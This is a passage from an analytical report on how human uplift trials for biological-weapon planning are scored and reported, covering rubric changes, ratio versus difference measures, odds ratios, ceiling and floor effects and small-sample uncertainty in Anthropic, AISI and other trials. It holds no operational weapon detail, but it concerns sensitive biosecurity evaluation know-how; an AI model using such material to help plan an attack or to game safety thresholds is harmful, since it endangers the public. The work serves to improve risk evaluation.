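| Remove ten easy points that everyone earned | 15 ÷ 90 = 16.7% | 53 ÷ 90 = 58.9% | 3.53× | 42.2 points |
| Add ten hard points that nobody earns | 25 ÷ 110 = 22.7% | 63 ÷ 110 = 57.3% | 2.52× | 34.5 points |

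Adding ten easy points lowers the multiple from 2.52 to 2.09, and removing ten raises it to 3.53, well above Anthropic's 2.8× limit. Hard points that nobody earns lower both averages but leave the multiple unchanged. A developer could therefore lower the multiple, deliberately or by accident, by awarding points for basic facts.

### How a new rubric changed Claude Sonnet 3.7's multiple

In the system card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic reported two trials in which participants had 12 hours over two days to write an acquisition plan. Outside participants scored an average of 24% without the model and 50% with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27% and 57% respectively. Anthropic summarised both results as an uplift of about 2.1×.

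Under Deloitte's updated rubric, the multiple is 1.53×, as given in the later system card for Opus 4. Anthropic says in that card that it ran the trial during the previous round of testing. This suggests that Deloitte regraded existing plans, although Anthropic doesn't say whether Deloitte regraded all of them. Anthropic also doesn't explain what changed in the rubric or give the new group averages.

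Extra easy points could explain the lower multiple. If the old rubric had 100 points and Deloitte had added 25 that everyone earned, the outside participants' multiple would have fallen from 50 ÷ 24 = 2.08 to 75 ÷ 49 = 1.53 (own arithmetic). Stricter marking of the assisted plans could also have lowered it.

Whatever the cause, Sonnet 3.7's multiple fell by 0.57, while the gap between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 under the new rubric is 0.17 (1.70 − 1.53). Comparing Sonnet 4's figure with the first published figure for Sonnet 3.7 would therefore suggest that the newer model helped people less, although it helped them slightly more under the new rubric.

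Both system cards used the same limits, 2.8× and 5×. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's multiple in the same proportion as Sonnet 3.7's, Opus 4 would have scored about 3.5× (2.53 × 2.1 ÷ 1.53, own arithmetic), which is above the lower limit instead of below it. The proportion could easily differ between models, so this isn't an estimate of what Deloitte would have found. But a limit keeps the same meaning only if the rubric doesn't change, or if the developer adjusts the limit when it does.

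The new rubric may well be better, but organisers who change a rubric should publish the group averages under both versions so that readers can compare models fairly.

### How far graders can be trusted

OpenAI blinded its human graders to whether a participant had used a model. Mouton and colleagues do not mention blinding, and Anthropic does not say whether Deloitte's graders knew which participants had Claude. Blinding probably works less well in these trials than in a multiple-choice test, because an experienced grader may recognise text written by a model. Organisers could ask graders to guess each plan's group, then report how often the guesses were right.

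Experts can also disagree about the same answer. In a separate Anthropic test, outside experts grade answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, using a rubric for each question. Anthropic considers this test's scoring unreliable because people do the grading. It doesn't raise the same concern about the acquisition trial, although people graded those plans too. RAND's experts mostly agreed from the start, but their discussion still lowered scores by more than twice the 0.22-point gap between the groups. If a discussion lowers every plan's score by the same amount, the gap stays the same but the ratio between the groups' scores changes.

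Percentage agreement can make graders look more consistent than they are, because graders who choose between a few options often agree by chance. Kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of clinical notes, model graders without a rubric agreed 66% of the time on how serious an error was, but their kappa was only 0.177. A different pair of graders with a written rubric had a kappa of 0.662. The rubric also made the graders stricter, so a clearer rubric can change the average score as well as agreement.

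Marking each criterion only as met or unmet may make grading more consistent. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), which studied AI-written research reports, found that allowing partial credit lowered agreement between human and model graders by about 20 percentage points. Some of that drop occurs because graders are less likely to agree by chance when they have more options. Removing partial credit also discards information about plans that nearly meet a criterion.

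Automated graders are cheaper than experts and can regrade every plan whenever the rubric changes. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, tested one at RAND on laboratory protocols that 11 language models had written. The grader appeared to match human experts, but the researchers called this result preliminary and wanted a more rigorous study. They also had trouble writing rubrics that handled the order of steps properly, and gated points depend on that order. OpenAI used an automated grader only as a final check, after two human experts.

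Evidence from other fields is mixed on how closely automated graders match human ones. In *LabCompiler* (2026), two blinded experts and model graders scored laboratory protocol tasks with the same rubrics, and their overall scores differed by less than two percentage points. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the correlation between automated and human scores was only 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Human graders agreed with one another about as closely, so the low correlation doesn't show that the automated grader was worse than a person.

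Close agreement on averages is more relevant to a multiple, because the developer divides one average by another. But even a small error in the control group's average matters when that average is low. If graders marked the control group in the Opus 4 trial 1.8 points too high or too low, the true multiple would be 2.72 (63 ÷ 23.2) or 2.35 (63 ÷ 26.8) instead of 2.52 (own arithmetic).

### The advantage of long answers

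People with a model can hand in much longer plans than people without one, because the model does the writing. If a rubric awards points for each detail and deducts nothing for mistakes, a longer plan has more chances to score. OpenAI noticed that participants with a model tended to write longer answers and suggested that people using the internet may not write down every relevant detail they find.

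In a hypothetical example, two participants find the same 12 details that a rubric asks for. The one with only the internet writes down six, and the one with the model pastes in all 12. The uplift multiple is 2, even though the participant with the model found nothing that the other hadn't found online. The longer plan might still be more useful to someone else who had to follow it, so part of its advantage could be real.

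Long answers can also earn points without being useful. A participant who lists four methods for a step may get credit because one of them is right, but someone carrying out the plan would need to know which one to choose. Automated graders may make this worse if they are better at checking what a text contains than at detecting what it leaves out, the weakness named in the title of *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A long plan can then lose too few points for a missing step.

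Length does not always raise scores. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a test of medical answers, gives values of 0.038 and 0.046 for the relationship between length and rubric accuracy. If these are correlations, longer answers did hardly any better. But this result may not apply to a plan-scoring trial, because the test scored only models, which can easily write at length, while the trial compares people who have a model to write for them with people who don't.

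Organisers can reduce the advantage by setting a word limit, deducting points for wrong statements or requiring participants to choose one method for each step. A word limit is the easiest to enforce, but it may remove details that would make a plan more dangerous. Requiring a single choice keeps those details and tests whether participants can tell a good method from a bad one.

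## Reporting uplift as a ratio, a difference or a share of plans above a bar

After scoring the plans, the organisers have to choose how to compare the two groups. Anthropic divided one group's mean score by the other's and reported 2.53× for Opus 4. It could also have subtracted one mean from the other, or compared the share of plans in each group that were good enough to cause concern. Evaluators who agree on every grade can still disagree about which of two models is more dangerous if they use different measures.

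### Six measures

In the formulas below, C is the control group's mean plan score and A is the assisted group's, both in per cent. A bar is a minimum standard that a plan passes or fails, such as having no critical failures. The share of plans that pass is q in the control group and p in the assisted group, and s is the standard deviation of plan scores within the groups. The last column is this report's own arithmetic from the published means of 25% and 63%.

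| Measure | Formula | Question it answers | Opus 4 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift ratio | A ÷ C | How many times as high did people with the model score? | 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52 |
| Score difference | A − C | How many percentage points did the model add? | 63 − 25 = 38 |
| Share of the gap closed | (A − C) ÷ (100 − C) | How much of what the control group missed did the model supply? | 38 ÷ 75 = 51% |
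| Risk ratio | p ÷ q | How many times as likely were people with the model to pass? | Undefined, because no plan was free of critical failures |
| Odds ratio | [p ÷ (1 − p)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)] | How many times as high were their odds of passing? | Undefined for the same reason |
| Standardised effect size | (A − C) ÷ s | How large is the gap compared with ordinary differences between participants? | 38 ÷ 13 = 2.9, if the ± is a standard deviation |

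The name "risk ratio" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness. Here the "risk" is the chance that a plan passes the bar.

Changing the rubric affects these measures differently. Adding ten points that everyone earns to a 100-point rubric would lower the Opus 4 ratio but leave the share of the gap closed at 51%, because the control group would still miss 75 points and the assisted group would still earn 38 of them. Adding ten points that nobody earns would leave the ratio unchanged but lower the share of the gap closed to 45% (38 ÷ 85). Neither change would affect the standardised effect size, because the difference between the groups and the spread of scores would shrink by the same proportion.

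The effect size depends on who takes part. A group with very mixed abilities has a larger standard deviation, so the same 38-point difference would give a smaller effect size. Readers also need to know the standard deviation to calculate the effect size. If the ± in the Opus 4 results is a standard error rather than a standard deviation, the standard deviation for 8–10 people would be 37 to 41 points (13 × √8 and 13 × √10), and the effect size would be about 1 instead of 2.9.

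### Why a mean score is not a probability

To compare Opus 4 with a study that reports an odds ratio, a reader might convert the two means to odds. If 63% and 25% were chances of success, the odds would be 0.63 ÷ 0.37 = 1.70 with Opus 4 and 0.25 ÷ 0.75 = 0.33 without it, for an odds ratio of about 5.1 (own arithmetic). Opus 4 would then seem to have crossed the 5× limit, although the ratio of the two means is below even the 2.8× limit.

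Treating 63% as a chance of success is wrong because it is an average share of rubric points. Ten plans that each score 63% have the same mean as six perfect plans and four that score 7.5%. With a bar of 70%, none of the first ten would pass and six of the second ten would.

Counting each rubric point as a separate success or failure would make a small trial look far more precise than it is. Marking ten participants' plans on 100 criteria would give 1,000 results, but they wouldn't be independent, because a participant who misunderstands one stage will probably lose several points for the same mistake.

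### Counting the plans that pass

Pass rates avoid this confusion, because each plan either passes or doesn't. They can also be closer to what evaluators worry about, since an attacker needs one plan that works and a group of half-right plans may contain none. But choosing the bar is difficult. OpenAI, for example, has used 8 points out of 10. In the invented trial from the start of the report, the control group scored 10, 20, 20 and 30% and the assisted group 40, 50, 50 and 60%, so the ratio of mean scores is 2.5. The risk ratio for the same eight plans depends on where the bar is set.

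| Bar | Control plans that pass | Assisted plans that pass | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 1.33 |
| 25% | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4.00 |
| 45% | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | Undefined |
| 70% | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Undefined |

With the bar at 45%, three out of four assisted plans pass and no control plans do, so the uplift can't be expressed as a multiple because the control pass rate is zero. With the bar at 70%, no plans pass in either group, so the model seems to have no effect, although every assisted plan is better than every control plan. A pass rate also ignores near misses, so a trial needs more participants to detect an improvement in the pass rate than in the mean score.

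The natural bar in the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* was completing the core sequence of tasks. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the completion rates as 5.2% with language models and 6.6% with the internet only. A reader can calculate any of the measures from these two rates. The risk ratio is 0.79, the odds ratio is 0.78 and the difference is −1.4 percentage points (own arithmetic). The two ratios are almost equal because success was rare in both groups, but they can differ widely when success is common.

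Counts are even more useful than rates. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that four participants with a model completed the core tasks, compared with five in the control group. One more success in the model group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 0.99, so a ratio below 1 means little here.

### When the ratio and the difference disagree

Anthropic's two trials of Sonnet 3.7 both had a ratio of about 2.1, but the difference was 26 points for outside participants and 30 for employees. Trials that match on one measure can differ much more than this on the other. In the four invented trials below, A and B have the same ratio, and C and D have the same difference. The last column holds only under the assumption explained below the table.

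| Invented trial | Control mean | Assisted mean | Ratio | Difference | Chance of getting seven steps right, without and with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 5% | 2.5× | 3 points | Below one in a billion in both groups |
| B | 30% | 75% | 2.5× | 45 points | 0.02% and 13% |
| C | 10% | 40% | 4.0× | 30 points | 0.00001% and 0.16% |
| D | 50% | 80% | 1.6× | 30 points | 0.8% and 21% |

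If a plan's score equals the chance that an attack based on the plan would succeed, an evaluator should use the difference. In 100 attempts, the model would add 3 successes in trial A and 45 in trial B, so B should worry the evaluator 15 times as much. The model would add 30 successes in each of trials C and D, so they should be equally worrying, even though their ratios are 4.0 and 1.6.

The ratio is the better measure if the plan score tracks only one necessary step and the model doesn't affect the others. The chance that the attack succeeds is the chance of completing that step multiplied by the chance of completing the rest, so making the step 2.5 times as likely makes the attack 2.5 times as likely to succeed, however hard the rest is. An evaluator with a separate estimate of the risk without AI could multiply that estimate by 2.5.

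Even then, A and B are equally worrying only if both start from the same real risk. That could happen if both trials covered the same task and A had much stricter graders. But if the same graders marked two different tasks, A's lower control score suggests a harder task and a smaller starting risk, in which case multiplying that risk by 2.5 adds less danger.

Most undertakings have several steps that must all succeed. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that seven steps with a 50% chance each leave less than a 1% chance of completing all seven. The last column of the table applies this arithmetic, treating the plan score as the chance of getting each of seven steps right. Assistance then adds almost nothing to the chance of completing all seven in trial A, but adds 13 percentage points in B. It adds about 120 times as much in D as in C, although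 C has the higher ratio and the same difference. In this case, the score that assisted participants reach matters more than the ratio or the difference.

The chain of steps is probably the most realistic of these assumptions, because one fatal error can ruin an otherwise good plan. An evaluator should therefore usually worry more about B than A, and more about D than C. The seven-step figures exaggerate the contrast, however, because attackers can often retry a failed step, and someone who gets one step right is more likely to get the next one right too. Both raise a low-scoring group's chances. Olvera also argues that AI mainly helps with early planning, while later steps depend on physical skill, so even a score of 80% need not mean an 80% chance at every step.

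A low-scoring trial can also be cause for concern. A mean of 5% could come from ten people who each scored 5%, or from nine who scored zero and one who scored 50%. The second result would be more alarming, because a developer with millions of users has to worry about its most successful misusers. And if far more people resemble the novices in trial C than the capable participants in trial D, smaller individual gains could add up to a larger total risk.

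### Two readings of "raw uplift"

Anthropic's upper limit, "total uplift ≥ 5× (or raw uplift ≥ 0.8)", combines a relative measure with what seems to be an absolute one. The second part could mean a score difference of at least 80 percentage points, or that the assisted group scores at least 80%. The table shows the assisted mean each version would require (own arithmetic).

| Control mean | For a ratio of 5 | For a difference of 80 points | For an absolute score of 80% |
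|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 85% | 80% |
| 10% | 50% | 90% | 80% |
| 16% | 80% | 96% | 80% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 25% | Out of reach | Out of reach | 80% |

A difference of 80 points coincides with a ratio of 5× only when the control group scores 20% and the assisted group scores 100%. With a lower control score, the assisted group reaches 5× before it gains 80 points, and with a higher one it can reach neither. Any trial that showed a difference of 80 points would therefore already have a ratio of at least 5, and the words in brackets would add nothing, except when the control mean is zero and no ratio exists.

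An assisted score of 80% equals 5× when the control group scores 16%. If the control group scores lower, the assisted group reaches 5× before 80%. If it scores higher, the assisted group reaches 80% first, so a model can meet the absolute threshold without meeting the ratio. The Opus 4 control group scored 25%, so the upper limit would be an assisted score of 80%, or 3.2× (80 ÷ 25). The group assisted by Opus 4 scored 17 points below that limit.

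The word "uplift" suggests a difference, but that reading makes the second condition redundant. Other details in the system card favour an absolute score. Its caption for the trial results calls the plan scores "raw scores", and two other biological tests in the card use 80% as an absolute limit. A model passes the threshold for stricter safeguards if it scores above 80% on the long-form virology tasks. For the questions about biological weapons, the limit is matching or beating experts on more than 80% of them.

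The 0.8 may also have originally been a probability of success rather than a number of rubric points, since the limits come from Anthropic's analysis of real-world threats. The choice of reading matters for later models. If another trial had a control mean of 25% and an assisted mean of 85%, the result would be over the limit on the absolute reading and under it on the other.

### The AI Security Institute's odds ratio

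The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, gives the result of a human trial as an odds ratio. Participants without specialist training wrote laboratory protocols for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from scratch. Those who used frontier models had "significantly higher odds" of writing a feasible protocol than a group with only the internet, with an odds ratio of 4.7 (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

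AISI's figure of 4.7 compares odds, so it is an odds ratio. Transformer's news article *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported it as "almost five times more likely", which describes a risk ratio. The two ratios are close only if very few people in either group succeeded. AISI does not give either group's success rate alongside the figure, so readers can only calculate what 4.7 would mean at different assumed baseline rates.

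If 20% of the control group succeeded, for instance, their odds of success would be 0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the assisted group odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 1.175 ÷ 2.175 = 54%. The assisted participants would be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, not 4.7 times. The table repeats the calculation for other control rates (own arithmetic).

| Control group that succeeds | Assisted group that succeeds | Risk ratio | Difference | Protocols per group that would give AISI's interval |
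|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 points | About 1,770 |
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 | 15 points | About 390 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 | 24 points | About 220 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 points | About 150 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 points | About 160 |

AISI doesn't state the number of participants or the confidence level with the result, so the last column uses the width of the interval to estimate the group sizes. An interval for an odds ratio gets narrower as the number of successes and failures in each group grows. The standard error of the odds ratio's logarithm is usually calculated by dividing 1 by each of these four counts, adding the results and taking the square root. If 2.8 to 7.9 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 0.26.

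If the groups were equal in size and each protocol counted separately, a control rate of 1% would have required about 3,500 protocols in total. That is implausibly many for a trial of this kind, so the control group probably did better than 1%, and "almost five times more likely" is probably too high. This estimate is rough because participants may have written several protocols each, and AISI may have adjusted the figure for differences between participants.

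The meaning of a share also depends on where the bar is set. AISI scores protocols that models write on their own using a 10-point rubric, on which a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. It then checked a selection of protocols in a laboratory. If the novices' protocols had to meet the same bar, a feasible one had no essential component missing, which is a more meaningful standard than a high average. AISI does not say whether it checked any of the novices' protocols in the laboratory.

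The interval lies entirely above 1, so the study is good evidence that the models helped. But without the success rates, nobody outside AISI can know whether most assisted novices wrote a feasible protocol or only a few did, or whether the internet-only group was nearly helpless or already fairly capable. The 4.7 is not comparable to Opus 4's 2.53, because 4.7 is a ratio of the odds of passing a bar and 2.53 is a ratio of average scores.

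### What to print beside a multiple

A developer that publishes a multiple should print both group means next to it, along with the difference and the share of plans in each group without critical failures. Readers can calculate the ratio, the difference and the share of the gap closed from the two means, but not the share of plans without critical failures.

| What to print | Opus 4 trial | AISI study |
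|---|---|---|
| Control group's value | 25% | Not given with the result |
| Assisted group's value | 63% | Not given with the result |
| Difference | 38 points (own arithmetic) | Unknown without the rates |
| Plans without critical failures | 0% in both groups | The shares of feasible protocols would serve, but AISI does not give them with the result |

A trial that reports an odds ratio should also give the count for each group, such as 12 of 60 and 33 of 60, so that readers can work out the risk ratio and check the confidence interval. When no plan in either group is free of critical failures, the developer should also report the average number of critical failures per plan. Reporting only zero for both groups would hide a difference like the one Anthropic reported, in which participants with Claude had fewer critical failures.

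It is reasonable to keep some results secret. Anthropic withholds certain thresholds and findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons because they are sensitive, and AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks private. An attacker might learn where a model is most useful from the success rate for a single named step, but would learn much less from an overall rate. An organisation that has announced a large odds ratio has also already disclosed that the model helps.

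## Ceiling and floor effects in plan scores

A plan can earn from 0% to 100% of a rubric's points. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are so close to the top that further improvement barely raises them. A floor effect occurs when plans of very different quality all score near zero. Both effects distort the uplift ratio. In the Opus 4 trial, no model could reach 5×, the upper of Anthropic's two limits, because scores were capped at 100%.

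### The largest multiple a trial can show

The assisted mean can't exceed 100%, so the uplift ratio can't exceed 100 ÷ C, where C is the control mean in per cent. The Opus 4 control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from every assisted participant would have given a ratio of 100 ÷ 25 = 4×, which is below 5×. The largest possible score difference was 100 − 25 = 75 points, so a model could have met the upper limit only if "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" means an absolute score of 80%.

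The table gives the maximum for other control scores, and the assisted score that each of Anthropic's limits would require (own arithmetic).

| Control mean | Largest possible multiple | Assisted mean needed for 2.8× | Assisted mean needed for 5× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10× | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 5× | 56% | 100% |
| 25% | 4× | 70% | Out of reach |
| 35% | 2.9× | 98% | Out of reach |
| 40% | 2.5× | Out of reach | Out of reach |

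A multiple of 5×, the upper limit, is possible only if the control mean is 20% or less. The control mean in the Opus 4 trial was too high for that. The trial could have reached the lower limit of 2.8×, but only if the Opus 4 group had averaged at least 70%, seven points more than it scored. Anthropic's two earlier trials of Sonnet 3.7 could not have reached 5× either, because their control means of 24% and 27% allowed at most 4.2× and 3.7× (own arithmetic).

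A result below 5× in these trials isn't evidence that a model is safe by that standard, because no result could reach 5×. A fivefold increase is quite possible in the real-world attacks Anthropic had in mind when it set its limits, because the chance of success without AI may be far below 20%. The 5× limit probably didn't affect the decision on Opus 4, which depended on the lower limit.

### How a stronger control group shrinks the multiple

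Better search tools, secret AI use and better incentives can all raise control scores. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, warns that incentives may dramatically affect how people perform. A developer that pays its control group well may therefore lower the highest uplift multiple its trial can show.

In a hypothetical example, a developer repeats the same trial for three years with the same rubric and time limit, and both groups improve every year.

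| Year | Control mean | Assisted mean | Multiple | Largest possible multiple | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 60% | 3.0× | 5.0× | 40 points |
| 2 | 30% | 75% | 2.5× | 3.3× | 45 points |
| 3 | 45% | 90% | 2.0× | 2.2× | 45 points |

With a limit of 2.8×, the model is over the limit in year 1 and well under it in year 3, although assisted participants write much better plans by then. No model could exceed the limit in year 3, because assisted participants would have to score above 126% (2.8 × 45%). The falling multiple fairly reflects how much the model adds relative to what people can already do. But it's a poor guide to what people can do with the model, which is what matters if an attacker needs a plan of a certain quality.

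In Anthropic's virology trials with experts, the assisted mean rose from 49.8% with Opus 4 to 66.8% with Opus 4.5, but the uplift multiple rose only from 1.82× to 1.97×. Anthropic gave both groups in the later trial four days instead of two, and the control group's score rose too. Dividing the published assisted means by the multiples gives control means of about 27% and 34%. The largest possible multiple, a perfect score divided by the control mean, therefore fell from 3.7× to 2.9×, while the difference between the groups' scores grew from 22 to 33 points (own arithmetic).

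### Scores near zero

When the control mean is close to zero, a difference of a few points can produce a large multiple. Suppose nine of ten control participants score zero and one scores 10%, for a mean of 1%. An assisted group that averages 6% then has a multiple of 6×, above Anthropic's upper limit, although its plans still score close to zero. If a second control participant had scored 10%, the control mean would be 2% and the multiple would be 3×. In the Opus 4 trial, adding ten points to the score of one of ten control participants would have lowered the multiple only from 2.52× to 2.42× (63 ÷ 26).

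Reflection AI's trial had a floor effect, with 17 of the 20 participants scoring zero. The Kimi K3 group's mean was 16.5 times the Beam group's (6.6 ÷ 0.4). Without the one Kimi participant who scored 56, that group's mean would be about 1.1 and the ratio would be 2.8 (own arithmetic). Three scores above zero are far too few to rank the models, although Reflection AI sees a "slight observed relative safety advantage" for Beam. The rubric may have made the floor effect worse, because each of its 14 indicators was marked pass or fail and participants earned nothing for nearly meeting one.

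A threshold based on the score difference is less sensitive to very low scores. Gupta and colleagues require a statistically significant increase of at least 10% of a measure's range, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. On a percentage scale that means 10 points, so a rise from 1% to 6% wouldn't count.

But low scores can also make it impossible to meet a threshold set in percentage points. Experts in that study estimated each plan's chance of getting as far as delivery, and their lowest average estimate for biological plans written or revised with the model was 7%. A group that averages 7% can't be 10 points above any control group. If the estimates were accurate, a rise from 1% to 7% would be alarming even though it would miss the threshold. The study also used other measures, such as technical accuracy, and an increase on any of them could have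 met the rule.

### When nobody succeeds, or nearly everybody does

Every plan in the Opus 4 trial had at least one critical failure, so both groups had a success rate of zero and the ratio between them is undefined. This is different from a multiple of 1, which would indicate no uplift, because the model might still have brought its users closer to a sound plan.

Analysts sometimes avoid dividing by zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each group. For two groups of ten with no successes, this produces a multiple of exactly 1, which looks like a finding of no uplift. One success in the assisted group would give 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3×, and two would give 5×. Adding a tenth instead of a half would turn these into 11× and 21× (own arithmetic), so the multiple depends mostly on which correction the analyst chooses.

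A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees without laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure. Five had only the internet, and five also had OpenAI's o1. Everyone who failed could try again.

| | Internet only | With o1 | Ratio (own arithmetic) | Largest possible ratio (own arithmetic) |
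|---|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Succeeded within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Allowing a second attempt cut the ratio by more than half, mainly because two more control participants succeeded. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which may have raised both success rates. With five people per group, either ratio could easily be due to chance, but the easier standard left the model little room to make a difference, as the maximum ratio shows.

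Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few or no control participants can complete. This makes sense for an evaluator who compares counts or differences, but if the evaluator wants a multiple, a control group in which nobody succeeds is as much of a problem as one in which everybody does.

### A full score and a working plan

A protocol could earn full marks without containing everything it needs, because Reflection AI's experts deliberately left several key indicators out of their rubric so that it wouldn't be useful to an attacker. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a significant gap between protocol and execution remains "even with a perfect-scoring protocol", because the work is difficult even for experts. If a group averages close to 100%, the rubric can no longer measure improvement, but the participants may still be far from able to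 carry out what they wrote.

The realistic ceiling can also be below 100%. If the rubric rewards optional details, a plan that would work might score only 80%. Organisers can check for this by giving experts plenty of time to write plans and having graders mark them along with the participants' plans. If the experts averaged 80% in a trial with a control mean of 25%, the largest realistic multiple would be 3.2× (80 ÷ 25) instead of 4× (100 ÷ 25).

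### Finding the effects in the data

The simplest check is to plot every participant's score. A cluster at 0% suggests a floor effect, and a cluster at 100% suggests a ceiling effect. If the median is 0% or 100%, at least half the group has that score. The mean alone can hide such a cluster.

Readers can partly check for floor and ceiling effects even if a developer publishes only a mean and a standard deviation. With a mean of 25%, the standard deviation is largest when a quarter of participants score 100% and the rest score zero, which makes it about 43 points (√(25 × 75)), or slightly more in a small group. If the ± 13% for the Opus 4 control group were a standard error, the standard deviation would be 37 to 41 points, and most plans would have scored close to 0% or 100%. That seems unlikely because all the group's plans had critical failures. The ± is more likely to be a standard deviation,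 in which case most control plans scored between about 12% and 38%, away from 0% and 100% (own arithmetic).

Pass rates for each criterion show where the problem comes from. In this invented rubric, ten criteria are worth the same number of points.

| Criteria | Control participants who pass | Assisted participants who pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 easy ones | 100% | 100% |
| 3 medium ones | 30% | 90% |
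| 3 hard ones | 0% | 0% |
| Mean score | 49% | 67% |

The multiple is only 1.37 (67 ÷ 49), but it can't exceed 1.43 (70 ÷ 49) as long as nobody passes the hard criteria, because the assisted group can't score more than 70%. On the three medium criteria alone, the multiple is 3.0. Organisers shouldn't decide to report only that figure after seeing the results, since they could pick whichever criteria gave the answer they wanted. They can use the pass rates to design the next rubric.

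### Remedies and what they cost

Harder criteria raise a ceiling if some assisted participants can meet them. Suppose the Opus 4 rubric had 100 points and Deloitte added 50 hard ones, of which the control group earned none and the assisted group earned 20. The means would be 16.7% (25 ÷ 150) and 55.3% (83 ÷ 150), giving a multiple of 3.3×, and the maximum possible multiple would be 6× (own arithmetic). A result of 5× would then be possible, but the same plans would produce a multiple above 2.8× instead of below it, so Anthropic would have to set its limits again. Criteria that separate good plans from very good ones may also be the most useful to an attacker, which is why Reflection's experts left some out.

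Organisers can pilot the task on a control group before recruiting for the main trial. They might aim for a control mean between 10% and 20%, which leaves room for a 5× multiple and stays clear of the floor. A small pilot can't reliably confirm that the mean is in that range. With ten people and a standard deviation of 13 points, a pilot mean of 15% has a 95% interval from about 6% to 24% (own arithmetic). Romero-Severson and colleagues expect that finding a task both hard enough and realistic would take an "immense investment" in volunteers. They suggest starting with a realistic task and making it harder, for instance by shortening the time limit. This takes less investment, but the resulting multiple applies to people under those constraints, and a real attacker might have more time.

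They also recommend splitting a task into segments that participants can attempt even if they failed the one before. In a plan-scoring trial, this would prevent one early mistake from reducing a whole plan's score to the floor. But it would measure skill at separate steps and would not show whether anyone could complete them all unaided. Organisers might also have to give participants correct answers to earlier steps, which is itself a risk in this field.

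The assisted group can meet an absolute criterion however well the control group does. For the Mythos Preview virology trial, Anthropic treated an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 in the assisted group as notable. But an absolute criterion doesn't measure uplift. If people with only the internet also met it, the task would have become easy for everyone, and the model might have added nothing. The trial still needs a control group to show whether the model helped.

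Error counts can show progress even when every plan fails, but they are a poor measure of how close a plan is to working if any single failure would ruin it. Ratios of these counts are also unstable near zero. Removing 1.5 failures is a 1.2-fold reduction when starting from 8 but a fourfold reduction when starting from 2.

Item response models, which exam boards use to compare candidates who took different exams, estimate each participant's ability and each criterion's difficulty from the pattern of passes and fails. In the simplest version, a participant whose ability equals a criterion's difficulty has a 50% chance of meeting it. The chance is 73% if their ability is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. Going from 88% to 95% therefore represents the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 73%, which partly corrects for the crowding of scores near the top. These models usually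 need a hundred or more participants, and they assume that a single ability explains success on every criterion. They can't fix the floor effect in a trial like Reflection's, because someone who fails every criterion could have any ability below a certain level.

Most of these remedies make new results hard to compare with old ones. Gupta and colleagues expect to recalibrate their rubrics and thresholds as models improve. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card omits the biological tests that Opus 4.5 had already saturated, which saves effort but means that newer models' scores on those tests can't be compared with older ones. To keep results comparable when a rubric changes, organisers can regrade old plans under the new rubric or keep some criteria unchanged. Regrading takes more work and requires storing detailed attack plans securely for years.

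## How uncertain the multiple is when groups are small

Anthropic reported 2.53× for Opus 4 without an interval, although each group had only 8–10 people. With different participants, the same trial could easily have given 2.0× or 3.1×. A reader can estimate the range from the published means and their ± values, but the estimate depends on what the ± stands for.

### Why noise in the control group matters most

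A ratio is less certain than either of its two means because it combines the errors of both. If the ± 13% in the Opus 4 results is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the standard error of each mean is 13 ÷ √9 = 4.3 points. That is 17.3% of the control mean and 6.9% of the assisted mean. The multiple therefore has an error of about 18.6% (√(17.3² + 6.9²), own arithmetic).

An error of 4.3 points therefore has a much larger effect in the control group than in the assisted group (own arithmetic):

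| True means | Multiple |
|---|---|
| As published | 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52 |
| Assisted mean 4.3 points lower | 58.7 ÷ 25 = 2.35 |
| Assisted mean 4.3 points higher | 67.3 ÷ 25 = 2.69 |
| Control mean 4.3 points lower | 63 ÷ 20.7 = 3.04 |
| Control mean 4.3 points higher | 63 ÷ 29.3 = 2.15 |

The control group contributes about 86% of the multiple's variance (the square of its standard error). An underestimate of the control mean raises the multiple more than an equally large overestimate lowers it, so multiples from small trials are slightly too high on average.

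The problem gets worse as the control mean approaches zero. *Ratios* (Franz, 2007), a guide for researchers who divide one measurement by another, describes an extreme case in which both quantities vary around zero and the average of many ratios is no more reliable than a single ratio.

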